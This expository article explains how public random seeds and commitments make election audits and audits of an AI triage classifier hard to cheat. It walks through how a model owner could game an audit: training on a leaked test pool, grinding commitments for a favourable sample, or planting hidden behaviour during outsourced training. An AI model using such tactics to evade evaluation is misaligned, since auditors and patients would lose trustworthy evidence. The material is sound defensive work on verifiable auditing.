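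The formula gives a larger sample than needed here, because it works for any error rate, and measured error rates vary less from sample to sample when the true rate is low. An exact calculation gives about 1,400 cases and allows at most 56 errors. A classifier with a 5% error rate would pass less than 5% of the time, and the better classifier, at 3%, would pass more than 98% of the time. Auditors who may stop early can often use fewer cases. A classifier with a 4% error rate meets the standard but would fail nearly half the time, which is why an election-style audit would go on to check the full pool instead of rejecting the classifier.

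### The draw in step 2

This protocol protects the auditor from a dishonest owner, but everyone has to trust the auditor to draw the sample honestly in step 2. Luck and colleagues note that a stronger type of proof could keep the weights secret even from an auditor who cheats. To make the sample fair, the audit would still need a public seed that appears only after the owner has committed to the weights.

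The seed doesn't keep the pool secret, however. If somebody leaks all 40,000 cases to the owner before it commits to a model, the owner can prepare the classifier for the entire pool, and every possible sample will look good. The audit would correctly find a low error rate on the pool, but this would be weak evidence of how the classifier performs on other patients. In an election it's enough that nobody can predict the draw, because the audit is only about the ballots in that election. A model audit also has to keep the cases from the owner until it has committed, which still requires trustworthy auditors.

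The same problem limits how often auditors can use a pool. After an audit with 18,500 cases, the owner has seen 46% of the pool, and after one with 1,400 cases, 3.5%. Partial knowledge of the pool can be enough for an attack, so a retrained classifier needs fresh cases. Luck and colleagues mention continuous checks on real users' queries and cryptographic methods that hide the test data even during the audit as alternatives.

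### Filing the answers before the seed

A model audit could also fix the classifier's answers before the draw, as a comparison audit does with cast vote records, but the owner would have to make two commitments at different times. The owner first commits to the weights. The auditors then give the owner the notes of all 40,000 patients, without the labels, and the owner files the classifier's answer for each patient before the seed is generated.

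The auditors can grade all the filed answers against the labels without any cryptography. Suppose they count 1,200 errors. If the classifier actually makes 2,000 or more, at least 800 of the filed answers, or 2%, must be false. The owner then has to prove that a random sample of the filed answers came from the committed weights. If 2% are false, a sample of 149 has just under a 5% chance (0.98^149) of missing all of them. This design therefore needs about a tenth of the 1,400 proofs required by the other.

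If the owner could file its answers after the seed was known, it could give the classifier's real answers for the 149 sampled patients and have doctors answer the rest. All 149 proofs would be valid, and the false records would all lie outside the sample, as in the county with 1,500 ballots.

The drawback of this saving is that the owner sees the notes of 40,000 patients instead of 1,400. This intrudes more on patients' privacy and makes the whole pool unsuitable for testing the next version.

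### What else to settle in advance

The owner and the auditors need to fix more than the weights and the list before the draw, because they could also argue about the result once they have seen it. The examples below use the audit with 1,400 cases and a pass mark of 56 errors.

1. The labels. The bad classifier, with its 8% error rate, would make about 112 errors in the sample. Anyone who could revise labels after seeing its answers would need to change only 56 of them. The hashed list already prevents this. Doctors do disagree about urgency, though, so the auditors need a procedure for disputed labels before the draw, such as a panel that doesn't see the classifier's answers. In Colorado, audit boards read unclear marks by a published guide to voter intent, and record it if they can't agree.

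2. The grading rule. Suppose the classifier gets 50 cases wrong and gives no answer in another 40. If a missing answer counts as an error, the total is 90 and the classifier fails. If the auditors leave these cases out, it has 50 errors in 1,360 cases, or 3.7%, and passes. Both rules are defensible, and after the draw the owner would naturally prefer the second.

3. The pass mark. A sample with 63 errors has an error rate of 4.5%, and an owner might argue that this is below 5% and should pass. But if the auditors accepted up to 63 errors, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would pass about one time in five. Colorado has to publish its risk limits at least 32 days before election day, when nobody knows which races will be close.

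4. The sample plan. The plan should give the number of cases, whether the same case can come up twice, and whether the auditors will sample easy and hard cases separately. It should also name the claim under test, because an owner who fails on all patients might otherwise present the result for some group of patients on whom the classifier did well. If the auditors want the option of adding cases when the result is close, they need a stopping rule that allows for it.

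5. The software. Colorado's rule names the program that turns the seed into a sample and excludes later versions of it. If two versions produce different samples from one seed, whoever picks the version after the roll has two samples to choose from. The program that runs the classifier matters as well, because the same weights can give a different answer if the program cuts off long notes at 500 words instead of 1,000. The owner's commitment should therefore include this program and the score above which the classifier marks a patient as urgent.

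Most of these choices contain no secrets, so the auditors can put them in one public document, along with the source and time of the seed. They can publish the document's hash next to the list of cases and the owner's commitment. Waiting a few days before drawing the seed, as in Colorado, would give both sides time to find mistakes while correcting them is still harmless.

A correction made after the seed is published can favour one side even if the mistake was honest. If 10 of the 1,400 sampled files turn out to be unreadable, for example, replacing them would require someone to choose 10 other cases. Applying the election-audit rule for missing ballots avoids that choice by counting all 10 as errors. The better classifier, which would make about 42 errors in the full sample, would probably still pass.

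## Producing the public seed with dice or a randomness beacon

Once the list, the results and the rules are final, somebody has to produce the seed, a number that nobody could have predicted. American election officials mostly do this by rolling ten-sided dice numbered 0 to 9. Each roll gives one digit, and 20 digits make a seed.

At Colorado's ceremony on November 17, 2025, the first six rolls were 5, 4, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The Colorado Department of State published the full seed, 54023377576816319259, the same day in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

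### Who rolls and who may watch

California and Colorado have written the ceremony into their regulations. The table compares section 20120 of the California Code of Regulations, *Random Seed* (2020), with the Colorado Secretary of State's audit rule.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | At least 5 days | At least 7 days |
| Who rolls | Members of the public, whom officials pick at random from those present; officials may use staff instead | Members of the public, whom officials pick at random from those present; staff if nobody comes |
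| Length of the seed | No minimum in this section | At least 20 digits |
| Filming | Anyone present may film or photograph | No provision in the rule |
| Publication | Officials give public notice of the seed | The state posts the seed on its website immediately |

California added the right to film in an amendment filed in December 2021. A county that audits in two phases may need a second seed, and it only has to give an hour's notice before that roll. Orange County's *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the seed 92657835917072365834, which members of the public helped to roll, and points observers to a tool for recomputing the sample.

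Colorado has opened up its dice-rolling ceremony over time. The Secretary of State's staff rolled the dice at an online meeting in 2020, and staff were still rolling them in March 2024. For the November 2025 roll, the Secretary of State invited the public to take part, in person or by watching a live stream.

Other states have their own employees roll the dice. Georgia picked the employees at random for its roll on November 12, 2026, WSB-TV reported. The public roll at the State Capitol covered 14 congressional races and six statewide ones (The Atlanta Focal, *Georgia to Hand-Count Random Ballots in Statewide Audit of Midterm Results*, 2026). In Pennsylvania's 2022 audit, employees took turns at a table, each rolling one digit (Votebeat, 2022). Texas held its dice roll a week after Georgia, for a U.S. Senate race audit that state law now requires (photograph in KWBU, *Texas Secretary of State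 launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

Letting strangers roll the dice probably helps voters trust the seed. To doubt the rolls, a voter who distrusts the state would then have to suspect people whom officials picked from the audience a few minutes earlier. If employees roll, that voter can rely only on watching the dice.

### Why twenty digits

Twenty digits allow 10^20 different seeds, which is about 2^66, or 66 bits. The number of possible seeds has to be large because the program that turns a seed into a sample is public, so an insider can run it on any seed before the ceremony.

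Suppose the small county with 1,500 ballots used a single roll as its seed and audited 100 ballots. Only ten samples would be possible, and together they would contain at most 1,000 different ballots, so at least 500 could never be audited. An insider could work out which ones and switch 60 of their records without any risk. With 10^20 possible seeds, each ballot appears in about one in 15 of the possible samples, and a computer trying a billion seeds a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them all.

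Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, studied a related shortcut, in which officials open a printed table of random numbers at a random place and read on from there. An attacker with the same table can tamper with precincts whose numbers rarely appear in it. In an example with 1,000 precincts, ten of them corrupted, and a table of 200,000 entries, officials would expect to need to audit 368 precincts for a 99% chance of catching the attack, but they would actually need to audit 540.

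A cryptographic generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long sequence of unpredictable numbers, is safer than a random-number table for the same length of seed, because different seeds produce unrelated sequences, whereas two readings from a table can overlap. In Rescorla's simulation with such a generator, the chance of detection levels off before the seed reaches 15 bits, or about five dice. Encryption keys have to be much longer because an attacker can keep testing guesses for years. An audit seed only has to be unpredictable until the dice are rolled, after which it is public.

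The extra digits also compensate for biased dice. Even if each die could land on only three of its ten faces, there would be 3^20 possible seeds, or about 3.5 billion. With that many seeds, no choice of 60 records would escape the sample noticeably more often than with fair dice.

A long seed doesn't help if somebody can choose the last digit. A person who rolls last, can control how one die lands and has an accomplice with a laptop could compare the ten samples still possible and pick the most favorable. In the county with 60 switched records, a random sample of 100 ballots misses all of them about 1.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten samples does so is about 14%. Rolling all the dice at the same moment would prevent this.

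### Dice for every ballot, or only for the seed

*Election Audits* (Cordero, 2006) noted that none of the states then requiring audits specified how to make the random selection. Some counties used software that observers couldn't check, from the company that had sold them their voting machines.

Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill therefore proposed using dice in a 2006 paper. In the basic version, officials number the precincts or ballots and roll one die for each digit. A roll of 7, 3, 2 and 3 selects number 7,323. They roll again for each further selection. Anyone in the room can follow the process without trusting a program. Cordero found that some election officials were wary of dice because of their association with gambling, while others embraced them.

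Academics also recommended dice to a working group on California's audit law, as Capitol Weekly reported in *When Dungeons & Dragons meets California elections*. The group's July 2007 report proposed a legal ban on computer-generated random numbers in audits, according to Calandrino and colleagues, who argued against this position in a 2008 paper. They had three main objections to using dice alone.

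1. It is slow. At five seconds a roll, selecting 400 precincts takes over half an hour. Some audit methods need a random number for every ballot, and for a statewide race in New Jersey this would mean months of continuous rolling. For the triage audit, 1,400 cases would take almost two hours if every roll counted. With five dice and only 40,000 cases, 60% of the rolls would be too high, so the simplest procedure would take nearly five hours.

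2. One bad die can spoil it. If a cheat can keep a single die from landing below 5, no ballot whose number contains only the digits 0 to 4 can ever come up. The cheat can then safely alter ballot 1,420, though not 1,429.

3. People can watch a trick without seeing it. A roller might swap a die, or put a little glue on one side and rub it off afterwards. Observers can test the dice, but they can't prove that these are the same dice, in the same state, as the ones on the table.

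A physical draw can also be biased when nobody cheats. Alameda County, California, chose among 1,204 precincts by drawing numbered ping-pong balls from a rotating hopper, beginning with the last digit. If the first three balls gave a number from 205 to 999, only one precinct matched and the draw stopped. A number from 000 to 204 usually matched two precincts, such as 0150 and 1150, so staff drew another ball to decide between them. Hall (2008) explained in *On Improving the Uniformity of Randomness with Alameda County's Random Selection Process* that precincts that shared their last three digits with another, 34% of the total, each had half the chance of selection that the others had.

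Hall didn't think a bias of this size was a disaster, but one tempting repair, redrawing only the digit that doesn't fit, would have made five precincts about 67 times as likely to be drawn as most of the others. The episode is only partly an argument against physical draws, because a member of the public, Tim Erickson, worked out the flaw from the procedure. It's hard to imagine a member of the public doing that with a vendor's secret software.

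Calandrino and colleagues wanted to use dice only to seed a cryptographic generator. Officials, party representatives and interested citizens would each roll five dice ten times at home, write down the 50 digits and bring them in a sealed envelope to a transparent locked box. At the selection, officials would open the envelopes in public and a computer would combine all the digits into one seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust that computer. The seed is unpredictable if at least one participant rolled honestly and kept the digits secret.

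The states adopted the main idea without the envelopes. Officials roll dice in public to produce a 20-digit seed, and a published program uses it to select the sample. Orange County uses a sampler by Ronald Rivest, who had independently reached similar conclusions in 2008. Colorado's software is based on a generator that Philip Stark put online, although he had earlier co-written the California report that proposed the ban.

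A public roll is easier to explain than the envelopes but gives less protection. Each honest participant contributes 50 digits with the envelopes but may contribute only one at a public roll. If cheats could fix the other 19 in advance, there would again be just ten possible seeds. Fixing them would take a large conspiracy or a shared bag of loaded dice.

### When the parties can't meet in one room

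People who don't attend a dice roll have to trust those who do. An AI company, its auditors and its customers may be in different countries, so they may prefer a number that all of them can look up. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* gives three conditions for the source of such a number: people can verify the value afterwards, nobody can predict it when the list to be sampled is published, and nobody who might plausibly cheat controls it.

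The parties can also make the number themselves online. Each one publishes a commitment to a random number, and when all the commitments are in, they reveal the numbers and combine them. But the last party to reveal can already compute the seed, and may refuse to go on if it dislikes the result. Educated Guesswork suggests using a few large institutions that would lose their reputation if they did this. (The locked box has no such problem, because nobody can take an envelope back.)

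Lottery results are the simplest outside source. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses public numbers of this kind to select volunteers for its nominating committee. Donald Eastlake described the method in 2004 in a document known as RFC 3797:

1. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and say which future results they will use, for example three particular lottery draws.

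2. After the draws, they write the winning numbers in a fixed format. This matters because an extra space would change the hash.

3. A program hashes this text together with a counter to select one volunteer after another.

A lottery draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, or nearly 24 bits. Three draws give about 71 bits, slightly more than 20 dice. The last digits of share prices also work, though a trader might be able to shift a closing price slightly.

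A randomness beacon saves people from having to collect and format such results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that publishes a signed 512-bit value every minute. Each value is linked by a hash to earlier ones, so NIST can't quietly rewrite an old value. In a 2019 draft guide to beacons, NIST researchers describe how to turn a value into a seed. Users first publish a statement that explains what they will select and names the future value they will use. When that value appears, they compute

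seed = H(statement ‖ beacon value)

where H is a public hash function. Two audits that use the same minute's value will then get unrelated samples.

A group of companies and universities has run the drand randomness beacon since 2019, and each operator holds one share of a secret signing key. In every round, the operators use their shares to sign the round number. Once a set minimum of them have signed, anyone can combine the partial signatures into a single signature, and the hash of this signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the operators can't pick a value they like.

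The newest kind of beacon uses quantum physics. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (Kavuri et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes one that measures pairs of entangled photons at two separate stations. The results agree more closely than predetermined results could, provided the stations can't signal to each other in time. This is evidence that nobody could have known the results in advance. Separate parties keep linked records of hashes, so outsiders can trace each step from the raw measurements to the final 512 bits. In its first 40 days, the beacon produced a value in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

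| Source | Whom outsiders have to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public dice | The people who supply and roll the dice | Somebody swaps a die or controls the last roll |
| Lottery draws | The lottery operators | An insider rigs a draw, or the operator cancels or corrects it |
| NIST beacon | NIST | An insider learns or chooses a value early, or the service goes down |
| drand | Enough operators that the dishonest ones fall short of the minimum | Enough operators collude to compute future values, or too many go offline |
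| Quantum beacon | The laboratory that isolates the stations, and the parties that keep the records | An attempt produces no value, or the laboratory misreports its set-up |

Eddie Tipton, who was in charge of information security at an association of American lotteries, rigged draws by writing code that made the winning numbers predictable on certain days. He pleaded guilty in 2017. A draw with physical balls on live television is harder to rig this way.

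Colluding drand operators can learn the beacon value early but can't choose it. A model owner who learned it from them before committing could still cheat. Hashing the statement into the seed wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could keep changing the secret random number in its commitment, which changes the statement, until the seed gave a convenient sample.

Finally, the plan has to specify what to do if a value fails to appear. If the rule is to take the next value instead, an operator who dislikes the first one can suppress it and get another draw. With drand, the auditors can wait for the missing round, because the key and the round number already determine its value.

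### A later public value in a training audit

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a later public value to audit how a company trained a model. In its setting, a customer pays an outside provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The provider might skip some of the work to save money, or plant hidden behaviour in the model. Rerunning the whole training would catch this but would cost as much as the original job, so a committee reruns only a random part.

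1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and all the training settings, including the order of the data.

2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals. In the main cost example, a run of a million steps has a saved state every 2,000 steps, which divides it into 500 intervals.

3. The provider posts two hashes on a blockchain, one that commits to the final model and one that commits to the whole sequence of saved states.

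4. Everyone waits for a block hash or a beacon value that appears only after this, and computes

seed = H("audit" ‖ final model hash ‖ saved states hash ‖ later value)

5. The seed selects some of the intervals, for example 25 of the 500. The committee reruns each one from its saved starting point and checks whether the result agrees with the provider's, within a tolerance for the small rounding differences between chips.

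Without the later value, the provider could work out the seed before posting anything. Suppose it has tampered with 50 of the 500 intervals. A random selection of 25 misses all 50 about 7% of the time. The provider could keep making harmless changes to one saved state and recomputing the seed, and after about 15 attempts it would probably have a selection that includes none of the tampered intervals.

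Even with a fair seed, a small sample will usually miss rare cheating. A provider that tampers with a single interval has a 95% chance of escaping a check of 25 intervals. Su and colleagues therefore also require a deposit, about $493 in this example, from which the provider pays a penalty if any selected interval fails. In total, the scheme takes 14.3% more computation than unchecked training. In their tests of common shortcuts, the check caught every tampered interval and raised no false alarms. They checked all 1,000 intervals of each test run, so the result is good evidence for the check itself but doesn't test the random selection.

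Su and colleagues assume that the provider can't predict the selection, and leave open whether to use a block hash or a beacon. A beacon seems the better choice because whoever produces a block can discard it if its hash is inconvenient, forfeiting its reward. A provider that produces blocks, or can bribe someone who does, may therefore get extra draws. The committee also sees the saved states in OVIG, so the owner of a secret model couldn't use it in its present form.

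### A seed for the triage audit

The triage audit involves a company, its auditors and hospitals in several cities, as well as patients who will never attend a meeting. A good choice would be to combine 20 dice rolls with a drand value that appears afterwards:

seed = SHA-256(d ‖ r ‖ v)

Here d is the hash of one public document that contains the audit plan, the list of hashed cases and the owner's commitment, r is the 20 digits from the dice, and v is the value of a drand round specified in the document. The auditors could publish the document on a Monday, stream the dice roll at 10 a.m. the following Monday, and use the drand round for noon that day. Hospital staff and patient groups could roll the dice.

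The document has to be final before the dice are rolled, to prevent manipulation by the auditors as well as the owner. An auditor who knew which 1,400 lines would be selected could put easy cases on those lines while numbering the pool.

If the seed came from dice alone, someone who could control the last roll could choose among ten samples. A classifier with a 5% error rate should pass less than 5% of the time, but this choice could raise its chance to 40%. The seed should therefore also include a drand value published after the dice are rolled, for example two hours later, so that the last roller can't tell which digit would help. If the seed came from drand alone, colluding operators could give it to the owner weeks in advance, but they can't predict the dice. With both sources, a cheat would need the operators' help and some control over the dice.

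The NIST beacon could replace drand, but then a single agency might know the value early. The quantum beacon offers better evidence that its values were unpredictable, though it has a shorter record than drand. Lottery draws would also work, and hospital managers would find them easier to understand than threshold signatures. However, the auditors would have to schedule the audit around the lottery and agree on the format of the results.

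If the dice meeting is cancelled, the auditors should announce a new date and a later drand round before anyone rolls. For a routine quarterly audit, drand alone may be enough, because the dice mainly guard against collusion among drand's operators, who have little reason to care about one triage classifier.

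## Turning the seed into a sample and ruling out repeated draws

An audit of 1,400 cases needs 1,400 case numbers, and a seed is only one number. A short public program computes the rest. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, recommends this method for elections:

1. Write down the seed, a comma and the number 1.

2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of this text and read it as a whole number, which usually has about 77 digits.

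3. Divide that number by the number of items on the list, keep the remainder and add 1. The result is the number of the selected item.

4. Change the 1 after the comma to 2 and repeat, then to 3, and so on until the sample is large enough.

In Rivest's example, a roll of 24 ten-sided dice gives the seed 107432020578817523419453. With ",1" added, the hash is

97411546950308080061616750587378383961909559564631478751824138412344194481105

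For a list of 40,000 cases, only the last six digits matter, because a million is exactly 25 times 40,000. Dividing 481,105 by 40,000 leaves 1,105, so the first draw selects case 1,106. With ",2" the hash ends in 407379, which leaves 7,379 and selects case 7,380. (The remainders favour some case numbers very slightly, but by less than one part in 10^72.)

An observer can check this with only the seed, the length of the list and the four steps. Most computers include SHA-256, so the observer doesn't have to use the officials' software. The tool that Orange County recommends in *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* is on Philip Stark's website, separate from the county's own program. If the two gave different results for a ballot, anyone could find out which was wrong by hashing one line of text.

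### Repeats and batches

In 1,400 draws from 40,000 cases, about 24 will land on a case that has already been drawn, so the audit plan has to specify how to handle repeats.

Sampling with replacement keeps repeated draws in the sample. In *SOBA* (2011), a design for audits that protect ballot secrecy, officials examine a repeatedly drawn ballot once but count the result each time its number comes up. In sampling without replacement, auditors skip repeats and keep drawing until they have 1,400 different cases. Rivest assumes sampling without replacement for elections, while *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* notes that earlier polling audits sampled with replacement.

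Sampling without replacement gives slightly more information for the same number of draws. If ten of 1,000 items are bad, 100 draws miss all ten 36.6% of the time with replacement and 34.7% without. Either method works if the pass mark is calculated for it. But if the auditors calculate a pass mark of 56 errors for 1,400 draws with replacement and then count each repeated case only once, they would be grading about 1,376 cases against a mark meant for 1,400, which helps the owner a little.

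*Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (2018) offers another way to avoid repeats. It gives every item a ticket number, which a program can compute by hashing the seed together with the item's label, and the auditors take the items in order of increasing ticket number. One advantage is that small changes to the list don't reorder the remaining items. If the pool shrinks from 40,000 cases to 39,999, the remaining cases keep their tickets, while nearly every remainder in the four-step method changes.

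Some audits select whole batches of ballots. Rivest points out that the number of units an audit needs depends little on their size, so reading 200 single ballots is usually far easier than counting 200 precincts. Officials who select batches should give large ones a higher chance of selection, since a large batch can contain more errors. They can do this by drawing a ballot number and selecting the batch that contains it. In the small county with 1,500 ballots, drawing number 900 would select batch C. Batch D, with 450 ballots, has a 30% chance of selection on each draw, and batch C, with 250, has about a 17% chance.

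The triage audit might need something similar if the auditors can visit only a few hospitals to compare labels with the original files. Suppose one hospital supplied 20,000 of the cases and another only 500. If the auditors gave each hospital an equal chance of being picked and then drew one of its cases at random, a case from the small hospital would be 40 times as likely to be drawn as one from the large hospital. The auditors can avoid this by drawing a case number from the full list and visiting the hospital that supplied that case.

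### What goes wrong with ordinary generators

Statistics software can also draw a sample from a seed, but the draw may be less even than users assume. Ottoboni and Stark (2018) describe this problem in the widely used program R in *Random problems with R*. To pick a number from a list of length m, R multiplied a random fraction by m and rounded down. For most lists the fraction could take only about 4.3 billion values, which don't divide evenly among m numbers, so some numbers came up more often than others.

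The problem can be larger for longer lists. For a list of about a million items, the most likely number could be at most 1.0004 times as likely as the least likely one. That limit approaches 2 for lists of about two billion. For one list length of about 1.7 billion, R returned 40% even numbers and 60% odd ones. By the same formula, the limit for 40,000 cases is about 1.00002, which is too small to notice in an audit. R has used a better method by default since version 3.6.0, according to *Random number generators produce collisions* (2020).

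A generator can also have too few internal states to produce every possible sample. *Random Sampling* (Stark and Ottoboni, 2018) gives the example of choosing 10 items from 50, which can be done in 10.3 billion ways. A generator with a 32-bit state can produce at most 4.3 billion sequences, so it can reach no more than 42% of those samples, whatever seed it gets.

A 20-digit seed can't give more than 10^20 samples with any program, and there are more than 10^2,600 ways to choose 1,400 cases from 40,000. So nearly all possible samples are out of reach, even with the hash method. That would matter only if somebody could find cases that the reachable samples tend to miss, which a good hash and a long seed prevent. Stark and Ottoboni also looked for a practical bias in the Mersenne Twister, the default generator in R and Python, and found none large enough to show up in about 100,000 repetitions.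 They still recommend a generator based on a cryptographic hash, which they learned about from Rivest, with a seed from 20 dice rolls. This generator also suits audits because an outsider can check any single draw without repeating the ones before it.

### Matching the number to the paper

Recomputing the sample shows which ballots officials should have pulled, but not whether they did. If the draw calls for the 100th ballot in batch C, a worker could take the 101st by mistake, or deliberately because of how the voter marked it. Observers in the room can watch officials count to the selected ballot. If the scanner prints an identifier on each ballot, officials can also use it to confirm that they have the right one, though the identifier comes from the machine under audit. Rivest reports a suggestion that auditors photograph each ballot and submit the picture with their reading of it, which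 would let the public review their work.

Substitution is easier to detect in the triage audit, because a substitute for case 1,106 would not match the hash on line 1,106 of the published list. The owner's zero-knowledge proof should refer to the same line, because otherwise the owner could prove the classifier's answer for a different patient.

People sometimes want to choose a few items themselves. A losing candidate may distrust one precinct, and a hospital may remember a patient whom the classifier handled badly. Rivest sees no harm in examining ballots chosen this way, but they can't count towards the random sample unless the draw also selects them.

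### Why a second draw is hard to hide in an election

A repeated draw means drawing several samples in secret and showing only the most favourable one. This is difficult in an election audit because there is one announced public dice roll. To get a different sample, officials would have to roll the dice in public again, and people who saw the first roll would ask why.

When a company draws a sample on its own computer, outsiders can't see whether it repeated the draw. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes this problem for automated decisions. An official who runs a visa lottery in private could rerun the program until a friend's application wins. Publishing the winning seed afterwards wouldn't rule out reruns, because every seed correctly reproduces its own result. The paper proposes taking the seed from a public beacon.

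A beacon stops people from choosing the seed, but they can still choose what to combine it with. Karamuk and colleagues explain how the holder of a data set can make several commitments to the same data before the beacon value is known, changing only the salts or the order of the items. Each commitment gives a different sample when combined with that value. The holder then publishes the commitment with the best sample and deletes the rest.

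They calculate what this is worth to a cheat who has 1,000 items and must reveal 10% of them:

| Bad items among 1,000 | Chance that one draw misses them all | Chance that at least one of five hidden draws does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

With fifty bad items, five draws are still unlikely to give the cheat a favorable sample. But commitments take almost no effort to make, and about 154 of them would give an even chance of getting one.

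Hidden draws also weaken deterrence. If there is one bad item, a 10% sample catches it one time in ten, so the penalty must be at least nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. A cheater who can secretly draw five samples and choose which to report is caught only if all five contain the item. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

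If the owner and the auditors collude in the triage audit, they know which samples suit the classifier. A classifier with a 6% error rate passes the 1,400-case test about once in 2,000 draws, so 2,000 hidden draws give it about a 60% chance of passing at least once. At the speeds Karamuk and colleagues report, a laptop could prepare that many commitments in a few minutes.

### NoCherry, step by step

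Karamuk and colleagues designed their protocol, NoCherry, to stop cherry-picking. It uses a version of the drand beacon that publishes a value every three seconds.

1. Agree on a name. Whoever will rely on the audit decides in advance which signing key, series title and sequence number the data holder must use. For the classifier, the title might be "triage audit" and the number 3, for the third quarter. They also decide which registration servers must take part.

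2. Commit. The holder makes the list of salted hashes and signs it together with the name, the sampling rate and the number of the current beacon round, a.

3. Register. The holder sends this commitment to all the servers at once. Independent organisations run them, and they never see the unrevealed items. Each server notes the time and accepts the commitment only if the value of round a + 2 is still at least a second away. It refuses a second commitment under the same name.

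4. Select. When round a + 2 arrives, a public formula combines its value with the hash of the commitment to produce a seed, which selects the items. Each server signs a receipt with the commitment, the time and the selection.

5. Reveal. The holder opens the selected items, and anyone with the receipts can check them against the list. An item that the holder doesn't open counts as failed, much as a missing ballot counts against the reported winner.

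Without the last rule, a holder could withhold exactly the bad items. The rule also catches a holder who filled the list with hashes of data that don't exist.

The protocol fixes the round in step 2 because the servers don't communicate with each other. If each server used the next value after a commitment arrived, a small delay could put the same commitment into different rounds. In a test with three servers and arrivals spread over 1.5 seconds, this happened in 30 of 60 trials, and different rounds almost always produced different samples. With the round fixed, all the servers that accepted a submission used the same round for it, in all 807 accepted submissions.

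The name rule works even if most of the servers are corrupt. Suppose the audit requires receipts from three servers, and two of them help the holder register five commitments under one name. The honest server signs only one of the five, so the holder can get all three receipts for only that commitment.

The holder may still try to abandon a draw. It can compute its sample as soon as the beacon value appears, before anyone else has seen a receipt. If the sample looks bad, it could claim that a server failed to respond and request a new name. The people relying on the audit therefore have to check what every server registered under the old name. If any server has a commitment signed by the holder, that commitment is binding, and the audit fails unless the holder supplies all the receipts and items. Those relying on the audit should accept a new name only if every server responds and none has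 an entry under the old one.

This is strict on honest holders, since a real network fault can also fail an audit. A holder has between two and five seconds to reach every server. With the better of two timing methods, 14 of 140 trials did not complete at all three servers, and all 14 were at the longest artificial delays. Karamuk and colleagues suggest a later round as a remedy. A quarterly audit could easily wait a day for that round.

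### What a determined cheat could still try

NoCherry has not yet been used in production, and its tests didn't measure internet delays or clock drift. Its security arguments are sketches rather than full proofs. If all the required servers collude with the holder, they can backdate a commitment to before the draw, and no receipt will show that they did.

The names are probably the weaker point in practice, because signing keys are free. A company could run one audit under its own key and four more under keys that nobody connects with it. The protocol helps only people who insist on one key and one name from the start. For the planned video benchmark, Karamuk and colleagues intend to admit institutions by invitation and give each a single identity. They defer a public log of all registrations to future work.

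A model owner can also legitimately ask for another audit after making a new version of the model. Suppose the owner makes 20 slightly different classifiers, each with an error rate of exactly 5%. Each has just under a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, even if every draw is honest. No rule about names can prevent this, because each version is a different model. The hospitals would at least need to see the 19 failures along with the pass, so the audit series should have one public name for the product and a number for every attempt.

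### When the auditor picks the items in private

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tests language models on secret questions, so that the questions don't leak into training data. Outsiders can't read the questions, so an auditor has to check their quality. The owner of the test commits to each question, the auditor sends back a list of random positions, and the owner opens the questions at those positions. If 5% of the questions are bad, 100 random checks will all come out clean only about 0.6% of the time.

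This is good evidence for the auditor, but not for outsiders, who can't re-check the selection. An auditor who wanted to please the owner could ask the owner which positions to select, without needing to repeat a draw. Computing the positions from a beacon value would solve this without changing the rest of the procedure.

Private randomness is enough when whoever draws the sample is also the one who needs convincing. A hospital that tests the classifier for its own use can pick cases however it likes, as long as the classifier's owner can't predict them. It gains nothing from a public seed unless it wants other hospitals to trust the result.

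Rajore and colleagues point out that the owner could also show the auditor a good set of questions and then test models on a poor one. To prevent this, the auditor and the companies whose models are tested must receive the same commitment, and the owner must prove that the test used the committed questions.

### A public test set that many auditors can share

The design by Couteau and colleagues uses the public value to create the test cases instead of selecting them from a list. A formula agreed in advance turns the value into random numbers, which the generating program uses to produce the inputs.

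The owner runs the model on the whole set once and keeps the answers. Any number of auditors can then check claims about the model while repeating only a small part of the work. They still need some private randomness to choose which answers to recheck, because an owner who knew the choice in advance could falsify the other answers.

The same set can also serve several scoring rules. By their formula, about 74,000 inputs are enough to measure one rate to within half a percentage point, with a 5% chance of a larger error. Measuring ten rates to the same precision, with a 5% chance that any of them has a larger error, takes about 120,000 inputs, far fewer than ten separate sets would need. Sharing one set also prevents the owner from hiring five auditors and publishing the best of five samples, because all five auditors would use the same sample.

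The parties can reuse the set only for the model and rules they fixed beforehand. An owner who finishes a model afterwards can train it on the inputs it will be tested on. Couteau and colleagues place this case outside their framework and require a new certificate whenever the model changes. Choosing a rule after seeing the answers causes a similar problem. If an auditor searches 50 groups of inputs for the one with the most errors, that group will look worse than it is.

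To test a new model, the parties can wait for another public value and use it to generate a new set of test cases. They never run out of cases this way, but they could if they drew from the hospitals' pool of real patients.

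## Deciding when to stop: risk limits and sequential tests

Officials can compute as many ballot numbers from one seed as they like, so they still have to decide how many ballots to read. In a close race, the first 100 ballots may leave doubt about who won, and officials will want to read more. The stopping rule has to let them do this without raising the chance that they confirm the wrong winner.

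An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow it. Suppose a race between W and L is exactly tied, but the machines report a win for W. A tie is typically the wrong outcome that an audit is most likely to miss, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020). Officials decide to confirm W if a tied race would produce a sample this favourable to W less than 5% of the time. That is a sound test if they fix the sample size beforehand and look once. If they look after every ballot, W gets a new chance to pass at these points:

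| Ballots read | Votes W needs | Chance of this in a tied race | Chance that W has passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
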